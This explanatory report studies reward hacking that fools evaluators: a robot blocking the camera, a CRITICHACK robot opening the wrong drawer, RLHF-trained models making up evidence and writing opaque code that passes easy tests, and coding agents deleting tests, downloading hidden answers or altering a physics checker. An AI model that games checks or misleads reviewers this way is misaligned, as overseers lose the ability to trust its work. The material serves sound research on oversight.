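People can also wrongly think a robot has grasped an object. In one of the 2017 experiments, researchers used human comparisons to train a robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators rewarded this.

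The picture lacked information about depth. In a simple camera, a point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres away appears in the image at

(f·X/Z, f·Y/Z)

where f is the focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves both numbers unchanged, so all the points along one line of sight land on the same spot. A hand anywhere on the line between the lens and a ball will cover the ball, whether it is touching the ball or well in front of it. Size gives a clue, but a weak one. A hand 90 centimetres from the camera looks only about 11 per cent larger than the same hand at one metre, and a viewer who doesn't know how large it should look can't use the difference.

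OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth. The task and the way people judged it stayed the same. The post doesn't give the share of false grasps that evaluators approved before or after the change, so the case shows that people can be fooled this way, but not how often.

This hack earned a high training score, as the boat's did, but it also fooled the human judges, so a developer who checked a few clips from the same camera would probably have approved them too. A second camera or a test that required the robot to lift the object would have exposed the trick.

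Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found a related problem in AI-generated robot videos. In some of the videos, blur, shadow or an obstruction hid physical defects, and an automatic judge gave one of them 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. People can't check such a video against a second camera, because the scene exists only in the video.

### The wrong drawer

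Developers can miss hacks that are plainly visible on video because they are looking at summary numbers. In the most detailed example, *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. They counted a failed attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

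The robot had first learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent and failed in some other way in 68.7 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained it further on rewards from Robometer, a vision-language reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a video. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. They repeated the experiment with RoboReward 8B, the model from Lee and colleagues. As a control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way on a reward that the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer was open.

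| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Both rose in all five runs. Training on the simulator's measurement instead raised success by more and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged, so the extra openings must come from the reward models rather than the task or the training method.

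Luo and colleagues tested this by scoring the same videos again with a different instruction. When they changed it to "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher (0.75 on average) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). Its scores evidently depend on whether the robot opens a drawer and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake.

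### Why the usual checks looked fine

Robometer passed two checks that a careful developer would probably run. The reward model could tell successes from failures, and the robot succeeded more often after training.

The usual measure of how well a model separates successes from failures is the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.85, which looks good. But most of the failures were easy to recognise, because the robot had barely moved any drawer. Of 512 attempts, 88 succeeded, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in some other way. Wrong-drawer attempts were therefore only 17 per cent of the failures, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

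0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Robometer's AUROC is 0.54 for telling successes from wrong-drawer attempts, barely better than chance, but 0.91 for telling successes from all other failures. Easy failures were so common that they hid this weakness.

The robot did succeed more often after training, but the success rate doesn't show how its failures changed. Before training, the robot accomplished nothing in most of its failed attempts. Afterwards, it opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one.

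Anyone who knew the instruction should be able to recognise a wrong-drawer attempt from one clip, because the drawers are in plain view. Luo and colleagues did not test human viewers, but they say a person could sort the attempts by watching the videos. Someone who watched ten random clips of the trained robot would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong-drawer attempt.

It is harder to notice that training has made the problem worse. Ten clips of the starting policy would also have a 78 per cent chance of including a wrong-drawer attempt, so the viewer might dismiss it as an old fault that training hadn't yet fixed. To detect a rise from 14 to 25 per cent reliably, someone would have to check roughly 200 clips from each version of the robot. A developer who watches a handful will know that the robot sometimes opens the wrong drawer, but not that the reward is making this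 more frequent.

### How training multiplies the mistake

Robometer scored wrong-drawer attempts slightly below successes on average, at 0.61 against 0.64. Training still made wrong-drawer attempts more common because of the same exponential reweighting as in the earlier example of a language model with three possible responses, where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

Let q be the share of attempts in which the starting policy shows some behaviour, p the share after training and r the reward for that behaviour. Suppose training moves a tiny share ε of attempts from behaviour j to behaviour i. The average reward changes by

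ε(r_i − r_j)

and the penalty changes by

εβ[log(p_i/q_i) − log(p_j/q_j)]

At the best policy, no such move can bring a further gain, so the two changes must be equal. Dividing by εβ gives

log(p_i/q_i) − log(p_j/q_j) = (r_i − r_j)/β

This holds for every pair of behaviours only if each one's share grows in proportion to e^(r/β). The best policy is therefore

p_i = q_i · e^(r_i/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1.

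This example uses the robot's real starting shares and simplified scores. The reward model gives 0.7 to any attempt that opens a drawer, right or wrong, and 0.3 to everything else, and β is 0.4.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | e^(score/0.4) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.7 | 5.75 | 0.99 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.7 | 5.75 | 0.81 | 25% |
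| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.3 | 2.12 | 1.45 | 45% |

Training makes both kinds of drawer opening more common and the other failures rarer. With gentle training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts, which is about 0.43 in this example. The robot can therefore open the wrong drawer more often even if that scores no higher than opening the right one. Harder training wouldn't fix the problem. As β approaches zero, the other failures disappear but the ratio between the right and wrong drawers stays the same, and the robot ends up opening the wrong one 45 per cent of the time.

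Luo and colleagues applied the formula to Robometer's scores for the 512 starting attempts, setting β to match the rise in score from training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and the hack, opening the wrong drawer, by 7.2. Over eight training runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the hack. Some error is expected because the formula can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while training also creates new ones.

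If the wrong object scores highest, strong training can make the robot choose it more often and succeed less. In some runs, Luo and colleagues left the robot's policy fixed and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 patterns of random noise that the policy turns into movements. The selector settled on the patterns with the highest Robometer scores. In one of these runs, wrong-drawer attempts rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer tracking successes would have noticed this at once, but the milder version is harder to catch because the robot really is improving.

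### Predicting the hack and repairing the reward

The formula uses only the starting policy's behaviour and the reward model's scores, so it can predict a hack before training begins. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer also gave higher scores when the robot stacked whichever cube had started lower in the camera's view. Training should therefore make the robot stack the decoy more often when the decoy is a nearly identical red and starts in the lower position.

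The researchers wrote down predictions for three arrangements before training. In the first, the near-red decoy was in the favoured position. They predicted more wrong stacks, and these rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. In the second, the two cubes were swapped. They predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero. In the third, they moved the target back to the upper position and trained the robot on both the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer could distinguish blue from red, and its scores across the two decoys favoured the target's position. They again predicted no increase, and wrong stacks again fell to zero.

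This hack would be harder to spot than the wrong drawer. The near-red decoy cube's colour was 90% of the way from blue to the target's red, so someone judging clips quickly could confuse the two cubes, especially if they didn't see both at once.

The drawer hack also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran policies trained only in simulation on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one and 120 trials for each kind of reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent after Robometer training and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and to 20.0 per cent with the simulator's measurement. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer openings has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points, but all three Robometer-trained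 policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on the simulator's measurement.

The repair removes the evidence that misleads the reward model. After each simulated attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again and scored them with the same Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61.

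Training on the repaired reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. On the physical robot, the rate of wrong-drawer openings was 10.8 per cent. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot stopped stacking the decoy entirely, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the resetting.

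A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an object not named in the task moved, failed on the drawers. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot also moved another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training on that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The repair that worked needs a simulator, because half of a real scene can't be returned to an earlier state and filmed again.

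Luo and colleagues also propose a check that works on real robots. Before training, a developer runs the starting policy, sorts the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check predicted correctly in all nine experiments where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to sort by watching the videos.

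The check can only find mistakes that the starting policy already makes and that someone has thought to label. It would miss a robot that learns later in training to hide a ball behind its hand.

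## Do people become worse judges of a language model trained on human approval?

In the main experiment on this question, by Wen and colleagues in 2024, people approved far more wrong answers from language models after the models were trained on a stand-in for human approval than before. The experiment tested whether ordinary RLHF produces hacks that also fool people. The robot that hid a ball behind its hand fooled people because the camera didn't show depth. In this experiment, the evaluators could see the whole program, or the whole passage that an answer was about, and they still missed more errors after the models were trained.

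Wrong outputs had become harder to recognise. The evaluators' own skill had not declined, since the same pool of people judged both versions of each model without knowing which was which.

All the numbers below should be read with caution because the models had 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, and because there is a serious dispute about how the researchers trained the question-answering models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out this dispute in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), after rerunning part of the work.

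### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. QuALITY normally offers four answers, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. Evaluators had three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes about fifteen minutes, so they had to skim, search for key words or trust the argument.

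A time limit makes QuALITY much harder. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), unaided people with a time limit answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best-known human team without one scored above 86 per cent.

The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every unit test. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

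The starting models were Llama-2-7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs, each first trained to imitate good examples. Wen and colleagues then trained them further on three different rewards:

- **A task-specific reward for questions.** This reward model learned from people's earlier verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- **A general reward for questions.** This one learned from 38,716 preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models and pick the better one.
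- **A reward for programs.** There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how their evaluators worked. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise.

The third reward, which used the easy tests, predicted the evaluators' verdicts fairly well, and better than true correctness did. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63.

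### The evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired 45people through the freelance site Upwork to judge answers, and kept 35 after a practice round. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. To judge programs, they hired 20 people and kept 10, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. The practice round removed people who agreed with the model blindly, wrote careless tests or submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than the anonymous users whose clicks developers often use to train and rank real chatbots.

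Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and a rating above 50 counted as approval. No evaluator judged the same question twice.

People earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence or $4 at 75 per cent, an unsure answer earned $2, and an incorrect verdict earned $2 at 75 per cent or $1 at full confidence. Claiming full confidence therefore pays more on average than claiming 75 per cent whenever the chance of being right exceeds one in six, so the confidence levels are not reliable as probabilities. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. The scheme may have raised the number of mistaken approvals, but it applied to both versions of each model and can't easily explain a difference between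 them.

### More approval, little more correctness

The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions or problems in each set-up. The false positive rate covers only the items that both versions of a model got wrong, so that the two versions' rates are based on equally hard items.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
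| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The catch rate for programs dropped from about 70 per cent to 52 per cent. For questions, it dropped from 59 to 35 per cent with the task-specific reward and from 53 to 30 per cent with the general reward.

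With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong about the trained model 58.5 per cent of the time. They would have been wrong about 50 per cent of the time if they had ignored the argument and guessed at random.

People also became more confident in their mistaken judgments after the model was trained. For questions, they were fully confident in more of the wrong answers. For programs, most of the increase was at 75 per cent confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

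Each false positive rate is based on roughly 100 items, so the increases have a margin of error of about 13 points. It is fairly certain that the rate rose on both tasks, but the 18-point and 24-point increases are too close to show which task had the larger one.

### What this does to a pile of approved programs

Suppose a company has 100 programs from the starting model, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the correct ones. They approve 45 correct programs and, at a false positive rate of 29.6 per cent, about 15 wrong ones. A quarter of the approved programs are wrong. After RLHF the false positive rate is 47.9 per cent, so the reviewers approve the same 45 correct programs and about 24 wrong ones, and the wrong share rises to 35 per cent. In general,

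wrong share of approved programs = w·f / (w·f + (1 − w)·t)

where w is the share of all programs that are wrong, f is the false positive rate and t is the share of correct programs that reviewers approve.

The company would be encouraged to see approvals rise from 60 to 69 programs in 100, but it couldn't tell from that figure whether the code had become better or only more convincing.

The assumption that evaluators approve 90 per cent of correct programs is probably too high for this experiment. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at about 35 per cent. If that holds for the programs the evaluators saw, a false positive rate of 29.6 per cent accounts for only about 19 of their 31 points of error, and the rest must come from failing to approve about a third of the correct programs. With these figures in the formula, and assuming that training doesn't change t, the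 share of approved programs that are wrong rises from about 46 to 58 per cent. The estimate is rough because it applies a rate from items that both versions of the model got wrong to every wrong program, but it suggests that most of the programs the evaluators approved after training didn't work.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence. The starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators found the trained model's evidence more convincing. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model supported this with a vague paragraph about savings on subscriptions. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers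 and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed with the trained model's answer, citing the "statistics in the article". Even if the figures were real, a gain for the British economy wouldn't show that publishers would have more money.

In other cases the trained model quoted the passage accurately but selectively. For one science-fiction story, it argued that a group of robots called the Belphins were an alien race, citing lines that describe them as coming from beyond the stars. Looking up the quotations doesn't help much, because they are in the story. To catch the error, an evaluator has to find the passage that explains what the Belphins are.

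The trained model also stopped contradicting itself when it argued for wrong answers. The starting model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and finished by arguing for the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject the argument. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers also contained subtler errors in reasoning about cause and effect.

Some of the trained model's programs were worse than the starting model's but looked better to evaluators. One problem gives a list of 1s and −1s and asks whether the numbers can be rearranged so that a given stretch of the list adds up to zero. The starting model wrote a short, separate function for this check, which looked only at the two numbers at the ends of the stretch. The error is easy to see in so few lines, and the evaluators found it. The trained model used nested loops and conditions instead of a separate function. The evaluators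 couldn't follow its program, so they wrote tests, and it passed all of them. On the full set of APPS tests for that problem, the program they rejected passed 58.3 per cent and the one they approved passed 26.8 per cent.

Wen and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. The trained model's wrong programs had more branching paths and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time. Each evaluator had three to five tests, and these programs often passed all of them, whereas a wrong program from the starting model typically failed the first. The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but it had learned to pass easy tests, which are the kind people write under time pressure.

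Another shortcut for the evaluators was to scan for code that commonly crashes, such as a line that reads the next item in a list without checking that there is one. The trained model wrote fewer such lines. This is an improvement if the rest of the program is right, but here it mostly removed a clue that the program was carelessly written.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Evaluators paid at least as much attention to the trained models' work, so inattention does not explain their higher error rates. For questions, they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. For programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs.

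The error rate rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible people did not produce the result. On questions, it rose for 71 per cent of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76 per cent with the general reward. On programs, it rose for 90 per cent. A statistical test across evaluators gave p-values of 0.003 for both question results and 0.049 for programs. Chance alone would produce average changes at least this large about three times in a thousand for questions and one time in twenty for programs. The program result is the weakest because only ten people judged programs.

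In the most informative control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness, rewarding the question-answering model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. In a new round of judging on 160 items, correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the original rewards. So reinforcement learning makes errors this persuasive only when it rewards something other than correctness.

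Under this control, the question-answering model was not rewarded for explaining itself well, so its arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, even though more of its answers were correct. In the programming task, which had no separate argument to judge, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

### Why a probe found nothing

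Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe instead of human judgement. A probe is a small classifier that detects a behaviour from the numbers a model computes while processing text. Earlier researchers had built one for "sleeper agents", which are models deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. It had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, even though Wen and colleagues tried several improvements and reported the best result.

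A likely reason is that a sleeper agent has learned two modes of behaviour and has to represent which one applies, which leaves a consistent internal signal to detect. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes a tangled, faulty program may have no internal sign that the program is faulty. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that success against planted flaws is poor evidence that a detector will work on flaws that training produces by accident.

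### The model could not read the passage

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline, but Chandna and colleagues dispute that it was. They had meant to build on the experiment, and noticed while rerunning it that the trained question-answering model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

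When they read the code, they found that the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6 per cent of the shortened training passages and 86.4 per cent of the shortened validation passages did not. Its judgement isn't a perfect guide, but it answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly from the full text.

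The reward models did not see the passage. They received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, which matches the inputs listed in the paper's appendix. Without the passage, a judge can't tell whether a quotation is real or an answer is right, so it can at most reward arguments that sound good. Lang and colleagues, whose theory deals with evaluators who see only part of what happened, regard the experiment as the closest work to their own. The missing passage makes the resemblance closer than the paper suggests.

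The model usually can't find the right answer, and its reward doesn't depend on whether its answer is right, so it has very little to learn except persuasion.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up for the general reward. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, so the model had enough information to answer correctly. They also switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Training now improved accuracy, as developers would want, from 49 to 72 per cent, or from 36 to 70 per cent by the figures in their appendix. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52 to 50 per cent.

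They also ran a version with the new model and prompts but the old, shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that didn't happen in this version. This makes it hard to accept their claim that the two faults fully explain the original hacking. The choice of model or prompt must matter too. Their definition is also narrower than common usage, which includes a rising score with flat accuracy, and in the original experiment accuracy fell by less than two points.

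The programming set-up has milder faults of the same kind. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Helper functions take up space, so a tight limit favours dense code and may explain part of the loss of readability that Wen and colleagues attribute to the reward. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

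### The authors' defence, and what is left

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say the flaws in the reward were intentional. Real evaluators don't have time to check every claim against a long article, so a reward model that can't see the article imitates them. Popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and developers with less computing power than the leading companies still do this. They also point out that the effect on human evaluators came from training on the flawed reward, and that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly.

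The last point is a good one, because a hackable reward is the normal condition of RLHF and an experiment with a perfect reward would have nothing to study. The argument about realism is weaker. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes to search it for a quotation, so they could sometimes catch an invention that the reward model could not. The paper also says that people with no time limit gave the verdicts behind the task-specific reward, which makes those verdicts a poor imitation of judgments made in a hurry. According to Chandna and colleagues, those people had not seen the full passage either, but they had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The defence also doesn't address the other fault, since a developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly hide nine-tenths of the passage from the model that has to give them.

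A reader on the forum adds that other papers often cite the experiment as a natural case of misalignment. The authors replied that it is a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately build to have a problem they want to study. That is a fair description of the question-answering half, but it differs from the paper's claim, which contrasts its own "standard, innocuous practices" with other researchers' artificial set-ups.

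The rerun by Chandna and colleagues does not change the finding that evaluators approved 65 to 70 per cent of the trained models' wrong answers with the passage in front of them. If a model does learn to argue persuasively for wrong answers, by whatever route, careful people with three minutes will miss most of the errors. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have no evidence against this, and they accept that the underlying risk is plausible. But their rerun undermines the inference from the original experiment to ordinary training, at least for questions about long passages, because a reward for persuasion did much less harm once the model could also earn it by being right.

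The programming result has held up better, though part of it follows from how the reward was designed. The researchers found that evaluators tended to judge programs by whether they passed easy tests, and then trained the model to pass such tests, so it is unsurprising that its programs did. It was less predictable that the code would become harder to read, or that ten minutes with the full source code would do so little to make up for the evaluators' reliance on easy tests. A reward model trained on evaluators' actual verdicts would presumably learn the same shortcut, since passing easy tests predicts approval so closely, but it might also learn some of their better habits. The result may not apply to professional reviewers, who can ask for clearer code and run far more tests.

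### Approval before and after the facts come in

Related experiments suggest the same conclusion, though they didn't measure catch rates. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several families of models and concluded that larger models trained with more human feedback may have become less reliable. The models differ in size and data as well as feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on approval.

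*Machine Bullshit* (2025) isolates the effect of RLHF better by comparing the same model before and after training. After training, more than 80 per cent of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. When the model advised shoppers in a test, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. Paltering is especially hard to catch by checking facts one by one, because each fact will be correct.

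*RLHS* (2025) tested how people's approval of an AI assistant changes once they learn the results of its advice. Participants shopped with an assistant's help, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. They rated it again after learning how their choice had turned out. Assistants trained with RLHF on immediate feedback scored slightly higher on the first rating than assistants trained on feedback given in hindsight. Satisfaction with the RLHF assistants then fell sharply, by far more than chance could explain. The shoppers could judge the advice well once they knew what they had bought, but standard RLHF had collected its ratings before that point.

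## How well do reviewers catch reward hacking in real software work?

Professional reviewers reject a lot of AI-written code that passes its tests, but nobody seems to have measured what share of the reward hacks in that code they catch. The student evaluators described earlier had ten minutes to judge a short, standalone program. A professional knows the project and can send work back, but often sees only a few changed lines from a codebase of many thousands. Whether those lines are enough to reveal a hack depends partly on where the evidence of it appears.

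### Where a hack leaves its trace

Reviewers usually read a diff, which shows the lines that a change removes and adds. The crudest hacks are easy to see in it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 ways to hack a coding task. An agent can delete a failing test, or replace a real check with "assert True", which always passes. It can also hardcode the answers, so that the program looks up the inputs used in the tests instead of calculating a result for any input. A reviewer needs little knowledge of the project to object to any of these three.

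Even code that looks like hardcoding may not be a hack. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) shows a program with a long list of special cases, such as printing "33.4" whenever the result is extremely close to 33.4. An AI judge flagged it as a hack, but the program had already calculated the answer properly and used the list only to match the arbitrary number of decimal places the tests required.

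Other hacks look like ordinary code, and a reviewer has to understand the problem to see what is wrong. A program might give correct answers for small inputs and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Another might be far slower than the task allows, which is obvious only to someone who knows a faster method. In machine learning, a common fault is data leakage, where a model gets a good test score from information it won't have in real use.

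Some hacks leave no trace in the submitted work. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which messy telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. It found a public copy of the task online, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The file was correct and earned full marks. Another run earned the same marks by solving the problem from the records provided. A reviewer could tell the two runs apart only by knowing what each agent had done.

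Whether a reviewer catches a hack also depends on which record they read. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent had to write code that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its code included a function that rewrote the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, so nearly any movement satisfied the physics checks. In a comment on the function, the agent called the result "checker-friendly". Anyone who read the code would probably have caught this. But a log of the files the agent edited would not have shown the change, because the function rewrote the robot's description only later, when the checker ran the submitted code.

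### What maintainers reject

The closest thing to a field test of professional review is a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems that uses automated tests to grade fixes. Without knowing which patches came from AI, the maintainers judged 296 by five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 that people had written and the projects had merged.

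The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, all of which had been accepted before. They lacked the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch, and some of their decisions were matters of taste. They rated about 85 per cent of the human patches as at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. METR treated 68 per cent as the best score anyone could expect and divided every merge rate by it.

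The models passed the tests on about 56 per cent of the issues on average, and the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 21 per cent. The maintainers accepted nearly 40 per cent of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68 per cent of the human ones. Dividing 21 by 0.68 to adjust for the human acceptance rate gives about 31 per cent, roughly 25 points below the test score. METR's own estimate of the gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing AI patches.

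The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from about 54 to 80 per cent, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Core functionality.** The patch didn't fix the issue, or the fix had bugs.
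- **Damage elsewhere.** The patch fixed the issue but broke other code in the project.
- **Code quality.** The code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. METR doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers normally get comments and revise their work, and better instructions would probably fix many of the complaints about style.

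A rejected patch isn't necessarily a reward hack, since it may just be verbose or contain an honest mistake that passes the tests. The failures of core functionality are the most relevant, because there the maintainers found faults that the tests had missed, which is evidence in favour of expert review. However, the patches were fairly easy to review, since they addressed issues that human developers had fixed by changing only about 17 lines on average.

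We can't calculate a catch rate from this study because METR had no separate list of the hacks. Any hack that a maintainer accepted counted as a good patch. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and told them the patches had passed an automated grader, so the study provides little evidence about how they would react to an agent that had tampered with the tests.

It does show how often these reviewers accept sound work. They were strict, and strict reviewers will reject some hacks for unrelated reasons, such as poor formatting. Those rejections protect the project for only a day or two, because an agent can fix the formatting and resubmit the same hack.

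### How long a hack takes to find

Measuring detection directly requires a set of work where the hacks are already known. Deshpande and colleagues built such a set, TRACE, in January 2026. It has 517 transcripts of a user working with a coding agent, averaging about 26 turns each. The agent hacks the task in 268 transcripts and behaves properly in 249. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make each hack subtle and let it emerge gradually.

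Three software engineers with at least two years' experience then read the transcripts independently. They decided whether each contained a hack, named its type and rated how hard it was to find. Deshpande and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for whether a transcript contained a hack and 0.82 for the type of hack. If hacked and honest transcripts are about equally common, chance agreement is about 50 per cent, so a kappa of 0.78 means two engineers agreed on about 89 per cent of transcripts.

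The difficulty scale is more informative about ordinary review, because it is tied to time:

| Rating | Effort needed to find the hack, or to establish that there is none |
|---|---|
| 1 | Apparent on first inspection, in under five minutes |
| 2 | A few minutes with the logs or outputs |
| 3 | About 15 minutes, perhaps comparing expected and actual behaviour |
| 4 | 30 minutes or more |
| 5 | More than an hour, or expertise that the reviewer lacks |

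The average was 2.5, between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour, but the engineers knew they were looking for hacks. Someone reviewing code on a normal working day mostly checks whether it works and fits the project, and would probably need longer or not look for hacks at all.

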